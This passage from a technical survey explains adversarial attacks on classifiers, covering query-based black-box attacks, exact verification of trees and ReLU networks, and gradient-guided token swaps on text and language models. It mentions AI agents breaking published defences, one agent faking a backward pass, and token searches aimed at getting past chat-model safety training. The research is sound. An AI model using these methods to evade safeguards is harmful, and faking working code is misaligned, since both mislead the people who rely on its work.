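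The source of the advantage is less certain. Under the paper's formula, the network gets an ordinary cross-entropy update when it guesses correctly and no update otherwise, so the method amounts to ordinary training on a random selection of examples. The reward-trained networks also made 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the others, which could explain part of the advantage. The combined network still shows the warning sign of a hidden gradient, since it kept 46.91% accuracy when PGD used its own gradient but only 22.56% on images made with the gradient of the network that had ordinary adversarial training.

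### Agents that write the attacks

Breaking a defence usually takes a specialist who reads its code, finds what blocks the gradient and writes an attack that avoids it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on the subject. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

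The best results came from two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Version 3.5 broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 13% or 17% of the published defences (the paper reports both figures). Version 3.7 broke 13 exercises and 11 of the 51 published defences, or 21%.

The agents worked through four stages. Version 3.7 got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and carried out a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. When it could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was nearly always a step without a simple derivative, which is the problem BPDA addresses. On one defence, an agent supplied its own backward pass but made it return the sum of the pixels, which has nothing to do with the loss. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, no agent found the remedy. Old software was another obstacle,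 and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a success in their benchmark does not show conclusively that a defence is broken, because they may have run some defences with poor settings. A model could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving the agents the papers describing those attacks hardly helped. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

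These rates date from early 2025, and a stronger ensemble of agents soon raised them to 37% for the published defences and 87% for the exercises. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that such automated research should be the minimum test for a defence. Croce and Hein had proposed the same role for AutoAttack six years earlier.

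## Finding errors without a gradient

By 2015 researchers had many ways to attack a classifier through its gradient, but had hardly studied classifiers that don't have one. The most widely used of these are ensembles of decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The two tree ensembles misread at most 0.25% of ordinary test digits, but under every norm they could be fooled by smaller changes than the other models could. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial inputs on networks being too nearly linear, which suggested that trees might hold up better because they are far from linear.

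### A score made of steps

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and the results lead to a leaf, which holds the output. Kantchelian and colleagues give an example with two features, x₀ and x₁:

- If x₀ is below 1, the score is −2.
- If x₀ is at least 1 but below 2, the score is 1.
- If x₀ is 2 or more, the score is −1 when x₁ is below 1, and 2 otherwise.

The sign of the score decides the label. At the input (0, 3) the score is −2, and it stays at −2 for every x₀ below 1, whatever x₁ is. The input gradient is zero, so gradient ascent stays at its starting point. At x₀ = 1 the score jumps to 1 and the label flips, but the derivative doesn't exist there. An ensemble of a thousand trees has more steps, but its score is still flat between them.

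An attacker who can read the decision tree doesn't need a gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, start at the leaf that the input reaches, climb to the nearest branching point and look for a leaf of another class under the other branch. If there is none, they climb further. They then change only the features tested on the way to the new leaf. In the example, this means raising x₀ to 1. On MNIST, the total change was about a tenth of what their gradient attacks on other models used. The method handles only one tree. In an ensemble, moving the input to another leaf of one tree may not change the sign of the sum.

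Nearest-neighbour classifiers are flat for a similar reason. The simplest kind assigns the label of the closest training example, so the label can change only where another example becomes the closest. Papernot and colleagues attacked a smoothed version, in which every training example z adds a weight proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²) to its label. Suppose the only training examples are one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. The original classifier switches at 0.5 and is flat everywhere else. The smoothed version also switches at 0.5, but at x = 0.2 its probability of B is 0.35 and rises with a slope of 0.46. Smoothing helps less when the examples are far apart. If the second example is at 10 instead of 1, the probability of B at x = 2 is about 10⁻²⁶, and the slope is again almost zero.

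### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker who cannot see inside the model can use the gradient of a surrogate, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013. Papernot and colleagues tested whether this works when the surrogate and the target are different kinds of model. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST. FGSM inputs made for the logistic regression with ε = 0.25 fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the tree 87.42% of the time. The neural network was fooled least often, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the inputs were made for. A change of 0.25 to every pixel is large, and a tree that branches on single pixels may also misclassify images with random changes of that size, so the tree's figure probably overstates how much the two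 models have in common.

If the attacker has little data, the target itself can label more:

1. Collect 100 inputs and query the target for their labels.
2. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
3. Make a copy of every input and move it by a small sign step, using the surrogate's gradient for the label that the target gave.
4. Query the target for the labels of the copies, add them to the training set and return to step 2.

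The sign steps place the new inputs where the surrogate's output changes fastest, which is where the surrogate most needs correcting. The training set doubles each round, so three rounds take 800 queries.

Papernot and colleagues used this method on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's automated services. With a logistic regression as the surrogate, 800 queries and ε = 0.3, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and the Google model 88.94%. Both models already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. Amazon's documentation identified its model as a logistic regression, the same type as the surrogate, so that test was close to the easiest possible. Google had not disclosed its model type. Retraining the Google model with adversarial inputs did not protect it, and it misclassified 94.2% of the digits altered using a new surrogate.

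Neural-network surrogates copied the decision tree poorly, agreeing with it on only 49% to 63% of test digits, compared with 77% to 89% for the other four kinds of target. Yet the tree was the easiest model to fool with adversarial inputs made using models trained on the same digits, so an attacker who has suitable training data may do better to ignore the tree's outputs.

Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Defenders can also train on adversarial inputs from several surrogates, which worked against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. Both problems give attackers a reason to query the target during the attack.

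### Measuring the slope with queries

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the slope of the loss from queries. To use a central difference, the attacker finds the loss with one input raised by a small h and again with it lowered by h, then subtracts the second loss from the first and divides by 2h. For the logistic model with w = (1, −2, 3), taking h = 0.01 for the first input gives losses of 0.5090 and 0.5170 and a slope of −0.401, which matches the result from backpropagation. Estimating the whole gradient takes six queries, two for each input.

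Estimating a gradient takes more queries as the number of input values grows. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated the time needed for Inception v3, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Such an image has 268,203 values, so estimating one gradient takes 536,406 queries, two per value. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single step takes about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Their ZOO attack therefore estimates the slope for a small batch of values and updates those at once, starting with the pixels that seem to matter most. It also searches for a coarser change first and refines it later. They report that ZOO is about as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

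Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed a hundredth to a thousandth as many queries. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), changes all the pixels together in random directions uᵢ and computes

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where F is the probability of the target label, n is the number of directions and σ sets how far to look. Each bracket measures the slope along one direction, and the formula adds up the directions in proportion to their slopes. Suppose the true gradient is (3, −4). Along (1, 1) the slope is −1, which contributes (−1, −1), and along (1, −1) it is 7, which contributes (7, −7). The average of the two is (3, −4), exactly right. From the first direction alone, the attacker would have moved the first pixel the wrong way.

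On a real image, the attacker can realistically test far fewer directions than there are pixels, so the estimate is poor. With 100 random directions and an image of 268,203 values, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically about 0.02, which is nearly perpendicular. It still points slightly uphill, and over many steps the errors partly cancel while the uphill part accumulates. Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in an ordinary PGD attack with momentum. On Inception v3, with ε = 0.05 and a random target label for each image, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute a single full gradient by central differences.

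NES also has an advantage on models whose output changes in steps, such as trees. A central difference with a tiny h returns zero on a tree, since both queries land on the same step. NES estimates the slope of F averaged over random noise around x, and that average is smooth even when F jumps. For the example tree at (0, 3), noise with σ = 0.5 reaches the threshold at x₀ = 1 about 2% of the time, and the averaged score has a slope of 0.32. With σ = 0.1, the noise almost never reaches the threshold and the slope is close to zero. An attacker therefore needs a σ large enough to reach the next step but small enough that the average still describes F near x.

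### Square Attack

Gradient estimates inherit the weakness of gradients, because a flat or misleading surface looks no better through queries. Random search drops the slope altogether. It tries a random change and keeps it if the loss improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this efficient by choosing the random changes well. Under an L∞ budget the attack runs as follows:

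1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a random square in the image and, for each colour, a random sign.
3. Add 2ε times that sign to every pixel in the square and clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if the true class's lead over its best rival has shrunk, and otherwise discard it.
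5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller squares until the model errs or the queries run out.

A step of 2ε moves a pixel from one limit of the perturbation budget to the other, so nearly every pixel is always at a limit, where successful L∞ attacks usually end up. The first squares cover 5% of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, their sides start at 50 pixels and shrink to 3 by the end of a 10,000-query run.

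The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. A patch of constant colour shifts the filter's output at every position where the filter lies wholly inside the patch, and a square contains more of these positions than other shapes of the same area. For a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 patch contains 16 positions, a 4 by 9 patch contains 14, and a 2 by 18 patch contains none. On a ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 401 with scattered pixels that had independent signs.

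Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The table shows failure rates and the average number of queries for successful attacks. Bandits is a refined gradient estimator, and SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 queries | 1.4%, 727 queries | 2.0%, 394 queries |
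| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 queries | 0.1%, 129 queries | 0.3%, 95 queries |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 queries | 0.0%, 73 queries | 0.0%, 31 queries |

On VGG-16, the median was one query, so for at least half of the images on which Square Attack succeeded, the random stripes fooled the network without any search. The low median reflects the network's fragility as much as the attack's quality.

Random search is most valuable as a check on gradient attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an L2 budget of 2.5 to attack an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes. PGD left the network's robust accuracy at 69.2% after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts. Square Attack, a random search, reduced it to 2.4% in one run. Bandits did little better than PGD with restarts, at 32.4%, as one would expect if the gradient is the obstacle. SignHunter did far worse, at 94.9%,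 because its L2 version searches only the corners of a small box inside the budget, so an attack that doesn't use gradients can also fail because of how it searches.

Logit squeezing, another MNIST defence, kept 70.6% accuracy against one run of PGD, 5.0% against PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% against one run of Square Attack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack because gradient-based attacks can fail like this.

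### When the model returns only a label

Many services return only a label, without scores. Small changes to the input then usually leave the output unchanged, as with a single decision tree, whatever kind of classifier the service uses.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) solves this with the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually brings it closer to the original. Each iteration takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and then a small step towards it. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image; otherwise it returns to the previous one. Where the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary,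 and the attack shortens them.

The Boundary Attack's results come close to those of gradient attacks, but it needs far more queries. On ResNet-50 its median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, a gradient attack that steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. An attacker who only wants an inconspicuous change can stop much earlier.

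The Boundary Attack uses only labels, so masking the gradient makes no difference to it. It succeeded on all the networks with defensive distillation, where FGSM failed. On CIFAR-10, the distilled network needed a change about 1.5 times as large as the ordinary one (2.3 times in squared distance). Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities, though most of the changes were much larger than on ImageNet networks, and some were slightly visible.

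The Boundary Attack discards every step that produces the right label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those steps too. From a point on the boundary, they try many short random steps, multiply each step's direction by +1 if the resulting label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and average the results. The average approximates the direction of the gradient, and they prove that its expected direction approaches the true one as the steps shrink. This works only at the boundary, because elsewhere the short steps all produce the same label and so give no information about direction. After each move in the estimated direction, they return to the boundary with a binary search between the new image and the original.

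*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeds more often than the Boundary Attack and with smaller changes to the input. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries on the binary search by comparing two directions without finding exactly where each one meets the boundary. The attacker only needs to find one distance at which the first direction fools the model and the second does not.

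Ilyas and colleagues adapted NES to the same situation by scoring each image by how often it keeps the target label when they add random noise. The next table compares the resources each attack needs. The Boundary Attack figure is an average on ResNet-50, and the others are medians on Inception v3.

| Attack | Output the attacker sees | Goal | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label, ε = 0.05 | 24 | 99.7% |
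| NES | All probabilities | Chosen label, ε = 0.05 | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| NES, adapted | Top label and its probability | Chosen label, ε = 0.05 | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| NES, adapted | Top label | Chosen label, ε = 0.05 | 2.7 million | 90% |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Any wrong label, smallest L2 change | 1.2 million | Starts from an error |

The gap between the first two rows is largely due to their different goals, since producing a chosen label is much harder than producing any wrong one. The three NES rows share a goal, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how many more queries an attack needs when scores are hidden. Clarifai charged $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018 after a free allowance, so 11,550 queries would have cost about $22 and 2.7 million about $6,500. Google then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and at that rate the larger attack would take 25 hours.

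### Exact answers for trees

A failed search, with or without a gradient, gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, however often the attacker repeats it. Proving that an input is safe requires ruling out every change within the budget.

For trees this is possible because the thresholds cut the input space into a finite number of boxes, with the same score throughout each box. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the nearest error as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the example tree, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be 1 when x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The program has these parts:

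- p₁ ≤ p₀, because a number below 1 is also below 2.
- Each leaf has a variable, which must be 1 for the leaf that fits the tests and 0 for the others.
- The sum of the leaf values times their variables must be at least 0, so that the label flips.
- The quantity to minimise is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂, the squared distance from (0, 3).

At the original input, p₀ and p₁ are 1 and p₂ is 0, so the distance is 0, but the score is −2. Setting p₁ to 0 gives a score of 1 at a squared distance of 1. Setting p₀ to 0 as well gives a score of 2 at a squared distance of 4. The best solution is to move x₀ to 1. For a large ensemble, a solver fixes the whole-number variables one by one and abandons a branch as soon as it can prove that nothing in it beats the best solution so far. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this method the strongest white-box attack on trees and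 notes that if the program has no solution, no adversarial input exists.

The solver can take exponentially long. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input with a positive score, at any distance, is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble of trees. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause names three variables. With 13 clauses, each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and −13 if it fails. The total is 13 if every clause holds and at most 12 − 13 = −1 otherwise, so any input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

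Ordinary tree ensembles were much easier than the worst case, and the solver found the nearest error for all 100 test digits. The comparison between models is weaker, because Kantchelian and colleagues had exact distances for the trees but had to rely mainly on projected gradient descent, which may miss nearer errors, for the neural network and the RBF support vector machine. The support vector machine appeared the hardest to fool under most norms, but Han and Rubinstein later saw gradient descent get stuck on that kind of model. The trees were certainly fragile, but it is less clear how much sturdier the other two models were.

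Training on adversarial inputs only partly helped the trees. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million of these inputs during training, each with at most 28 altered pixels. The hardened ensemble appeared to need more altered pixels than any other model, though the solver had not finished after a day. But the ensemble became easier to fool than before under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

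### Exact answers for networks

A network of ReLU units also divides the input space into finitely many pieces, because each unit either passes its input on or outputs 0. The whole network is linear within each piece. Verifying such a network is NP-complete too, and n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that handles ReLU units directly and delays splitting into cases as long as it can. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the solver can still have to check exponentially many cases at worst, but it scales better in practice than earlier solvers.

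Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, were 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Suppose a unit's input v always lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. They describe its output r with one whole-number variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

r ≥ v, r ≥ 0, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ v − l(1 − a).

These constraints force r to equal v when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. Most of the speed comes from avoiding the variable a. The score of the logistic example is 0.4, and with ε = 0.1 it can range from −0.2 to 1.0. A ReLU unit that received this score could be on or off, so it would need the variable. With ε = 0.05 the range is 0.1 to 0.7, so the unit is always on and the solver can treat it as linear. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, only about 121 units per image could be either on or off at ε = 0.1,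 and for over 95% of the images the solver never had to split into cases.

Tjeng and colleagues could then count the errors that PGD misses. The table covers four MNIST networks with the same design. Each was trained to minimise a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss within the budget shown. The error rates are for all 10,000 test digits. The last column excludes digits that the network misread before any attack.

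| ε | Errors, no attack | Errors under PGD | True errors | Share of vulnerable digits PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD failed to find an adversarial input for 976 digits that had one within the budget. These misses were concentrated among digits whose nearest adversarial input was almost ε away. For such a digit, only a small part of the allowed region contains errors, and few starting points lead there. More restarts, or a margin loss in place of cross-entropy, would probably have caught some of them, and the comparison predates APGD and AutoAttack. Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could exploit this pattern of misses by training a network to have its adversarial inputs just inside the budget, so that it looks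 robust under PGD when it isn't.

When the solver runs out of time, the true error rate lies between the share of images on which it has found errors and the share it has not certified. For one small network trained by a different certified method, PGD found errors on 11.51% of digits and the solver on 14.36%, but with 20 minutes per digit the solver could only prove that the rate was no higher than 30.81%. Most of this uncertainty came from the difficulty of the proof. After Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero, the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%, while errors on ordinary digits rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

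The time the search takes depends more on how a network was trained than on its size. At ε = 0.1, it took 136 seconds per digit on a network trained against PGD and 3.5 seconds on one of the same design trained to be certifiable, because the first had over four times as many undecided units. The largest network in the study, with 107,496 units, took only 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PGD found errors on 76.52% of images for that network, close to the true figure of between 77.29% and 77.60%. But the network misclassified 72.93% of the images even without an attack, while the one Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD at the same ε misclassified about 13%.

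## Text and other discrete inputs

The input gradient describes how a model's output responds to tiny changes to its input, such as raising a pixel's value by 0.01. Text is made of discrete symbols, so it can't be changed by such small amounts. Early attacks on text classifiers therefore mostly ignored the gradient. They replaced words with synonyms or misspelled them, then queried the model to see how its output changed.

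The gradient still exists for text because a network first turns each word into numbers. Attackers can use it in two ways. They can estimate roughly what effect swapping one word for another would have, or they can adjust a blend of words and convert it back into text at the end.

### Whole counts and whole pixels

Some discrete inputs are still numerical, such as the keyword counts used by the PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013. A descent step may change a count by 0.3, but a file can't contain a fraction of a keyword. An attacker could compute the objective for every file that differs by one keyword and keep the best, but that takes many evaluations. Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing the allowed one-keyword change that best matches the descent direction, provided that it also lowers the objective. Requiring a lower objective stops the attack from jumping over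 a minimum.

Suppose the score's gradient with respect to the counts of three keywords is (−0.2, 0.5, −0.6), and the attacker can only add keywords. Removing one instance of the second keyword should lower the score by 0.5, but would risk breaking the file. Adding one instance of the third should lower it by 0.6, so the attacker does that and checks the new score.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), makes whole moves by choice. It seeks a chosen label t while changing as few pixels as possible, so its budget is in L0. For handwritten digits it works as follows:

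1. Compute the derivative of every class's score with respect to every pixel.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up their derivatives for class t to get α, and their derivatives for all the other classes to get β.
3. Among the pairs with α above 0 and β below 0, pick the one with the largest value of −αβ.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness.
5. Repeat until the network outputs t or the attack reaches its limit on pixels.

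The attack considers pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together. It fails because increasing it also raises the other classes' total. A second pixel, with derivatives of −0.5 and −6, fails because increasing it lowers the target's output. Adding their derivatives gives α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the two pixels make a very good pair.

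Of 270,000 attacks on a small MNIST network, each allowed to change at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% succeeded. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. A version that darkens pixels instead of brightening them succeeded 64.7% of the time.

JSMA chooses pixels using derivatives, which describe small changes, but then moves each chosen pixel all the way to 1. It computes new derivatives after each pair but never undoes a change. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change. It runs their L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. On their own MNIST network, it changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. JSMA also scales badly. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but an ImageNet photograph for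 Inception v3 has 36 billion pairs of values, and Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on it.

Image attacks face a weaker form of the same problem, because an image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attacks treat the values as continuous and round at the end. Rounding seldom matters with a budget of 0.1, which is about 25 levels, but it can undo an attack that makes very small changes. A change of 0.4 of a level rounds to zero, so an attack made up only of such changes would disappear. Carlini and Wagner's changes on ImageNet were sometimes as small as one level, so they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it with a greedy search that changed one pixel at a time to another whole level, and this search never failed.

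Rounding a pixel to the nearest valid value changes it by at most half an intensity level. Word embeddings are not spaced so finely, so the nearest real word may be far from the point a gradient step reaches.

### Scoring a swap

A text classifier reads a sequence of tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. The list of possible tokens is its vocabulary. The network looks up each token in a table to get a row of numbers, called the token's embedding, and the rest of the network works only with these numbers.

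Looking up a token's row in the embedding table has no derivative, but multiplying a one-hot vector by the table gives the same result. With three tokens in the vocabulary, for example, the second row is (0, 1, 0) times the table. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026) that this multiplication has a derivative, so backpropagation can continue past the embedding to the one-hot vector. The resulting gradient has one number for every token in the vocabulary, including those not in the text.

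Suppose three tokens A, B and C have the embeddings (1, 1), (1.5, 0) and (0, 2). The text contains A, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position is (2, −1). The dot product of each embedding with this gradient is 1 for A, 3 for B and −2 for C. Replacing A with B should therefore change the loss by 3 − 1 = 2, and replacing A with C should change it by −2 − 1 = −3. An untargeted attacker, who wants the loss to rise, would choose B.

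In general, replacing token a with token b changes the loss by approximately

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a = (E_b − E_a) · ∇eL,

where x is the one-hot vector, E_a and E_b are the two embeddings and ∇eL is the gradient with respect to the embedding. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the left-hand form. The right-hand form appears in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which uses it to choose swaps that make a text less useful for training another model.

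HotFlip attacks a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-character swaps. Computing the true loss for each would take 13,800 forward passes, while the formula scores them all after one forward and one backward pass. HotFlip can also insert or delete a character. An insertion shifts the rest of the word to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of N swaps, adds up their scores, and divides the total by √(2N) so that longer series don't score higher just because they contain more swaps.

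For most articles, it takes several changes to fool the model, and the best second change depends on the first. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search. At each step, it computes a new gradient for each of the ten altered texts it has kept, tries different ways to make one more change to each, and keeps the ten results with the highest total scores.

Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack change at most 10% of an article's characters. Within that limit, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. When any confidence above 50% was enough, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one case, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. The changes hardly affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.49%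 on unaltered articles and 85.71% on altered ones.

### When the forecast is wrong

The score assumes that the loss is a straight line all the way from one token to the next. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, and a targeted attacker wants to minimise

L(e) = e² − e.

The current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 0 and the gradient is −1. Two other tokens are available, at 0.4 and 3.

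| Token | Predicted change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| at 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.24 |
| at 3 | −3 | +6 |

An attacker who relies on the score will choose the token at 3 and end up with a much higher loss. The loss falls at first, as the gradient indicates, but it reaches its minimum at e = 0.5 and then rises. For tokens in the same direction, the predicted gain is proportional to their distance from the current token, so the score favours distant tokens, for which it is least reliable. An image attack avoids this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient, but in a text attack the points between two tokens do not correspond to any text.

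The usual remedy is to let the gradient propose and the real loss decide. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, attack the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 language models this way, with the aim of making them worse at predicting a passage from Wikipedia. The attack picks a share of the token positions at random and treats each as follows:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position.
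2. Make a shortlist of the 50 tokens with the highest predicted rise in the loss.
3. Put each of the 50 into the passage and compute the true loss.
4. Keep the token with the highest true loss, or the original if none of the 50 raises it.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the shortlist replaces 50,000 forward passes with 50. The attack now rejects any swap that moves the objective in the wrong direction, but it can still miss a good one. In the small example, a shortlist of one would contain only the token at 3, which the test would reject, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that no swap helps. A shortlist of two would also include the token at 0.4, which the attacker would choose.

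Researchers have also used these searches to test whether an altered input can get past a chat model's safety training. *TROPT* (2026), an open collection of text-optimisation methods, includes HotFlip and several of its descendants. It lists access to the model's tokens and gradients as a requirement for all of them, so these are white-box attacks. They are slow compared with image attacks. Ciosek and colleagues measured 0.1 to 0.2 attempts per second on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Cardoso and colleagues remark that an attacker may be willing to run a search for hours to get one result, because that result can work in many contexts.

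### Blending tokens

The alternative is relaxation, which replaces the choice of one token with something continuous. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), each position in the text holds a list of weights π, one for each token in the vocabulary, which are at least 0 and add up to 1. The network receives the weighted average of the embeddings,

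e(π) = π₁E₁ + π₂E₂ + … + π_V E_V.

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the weighted blend of tokens is an ordinary token. Otherwise it is a blend that no one could type, such as 70% "good" and 30% "fine". Because the weights can change by tiny amounts, the gradient is useful again and the attacker can take many small steps.

The attacker eventually has to convert the blend into real tokens, and can't predict from the blend's loss alone how well the result will work. Suppose the loss is e² − e and the tokens are at 0, 0.4 and 3, with the original token at 0. The lowest loss of any blend is −0.25, at e = 0.5, and many blends reach it. One is five-sixths the token at 0 and one-sixth the token at 3. Keeping only the token with the most weight returns the original text, with a loss of 0. Drawing a token at random according to the weights gives the token at 3 one time in six, with a loss of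 6. Another blend is about 96% the token at 0.4 and 4% the token at 3. Its token with the most weight has a loss of −0.24, almost as low as the blend's.

The attacker does better to minimise the average loss of tokens drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities. For the first blend this average is 5/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 6 = 1, so the attacker can see that the blend is bad. The lowest possible average is −0.24, with all the weight on the token at 0.4. Guo and colleagues try to minimise this average, so they search for a set of weights from which random draws are likely to fool the model, rather than for a single adversarial text.

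But a random draw is a jump and has no useful gradient, so they approximate it with a method called Gumbel-softmax. At each position the attacker stores a number θ_j for every token j, adds random noise g_j from a Gumbel distribution, and computes

π_j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v)/T).

T is a temperature. Suppose θ = (2, 1, 0) and the noise is (0.1, 1.5, −0.3), so the sums are (2.1, 2.5, −0.3). With T = 1 the weights are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04, which is still a blend. With T = 0.1 they are 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00, which is nearly the second token alone. Over many draws, the three tokens get the largest weight 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, matching the softmax of θ. The noise doesn't depend on θ, so backpropagation can treat it as fixed and compute a gradient for θ. A low T makes the draws more like real text but makes the weights change more abruptly.

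*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used the Gumbel technique on discrete inputs to train a separate network that chooses the changes. Guo and colleagues instead optimise θ afresh for each text. They start with a value of 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a value of 12 gives the original token a weight of 84%, and 15 gives it 99%.

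The attack's objective has three parts. The first is a margin loss on the logits, like Carlini and Wagner's, which pushes the classifier towards an error. The second uses a language model to penalise unlikely sequences of words, and the third uses another network to penalise changes of meaning. All three are differentiable, so gradient descent can minimise them together. The attack takes 100 steps with Adam, using ten random draws per step.

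### Getting text back

After the last step, Guo and colleagues draw real tokens from the weights, up to 100 times, until the model makes an error. They need several tries because the optimisation used blends, and a low loss on blends doesn't make every draw adversarial. They also attacked BERT, another language model trained as a classifier, without computing its gradients. They optimised the weights on GPT-2, drew up to 1,000 texts and submitted these to BERT. This needs only BERT's labels, whereas BERT-Attack, an earlier method, queries the model's scores to find word replacements. The table gives BERT's accuracy on 1,000 texts per task, with the average number of queries in brackets.

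| Task | No attack | Guo, BERT's gradient | Guo, GPT-2's gradient | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
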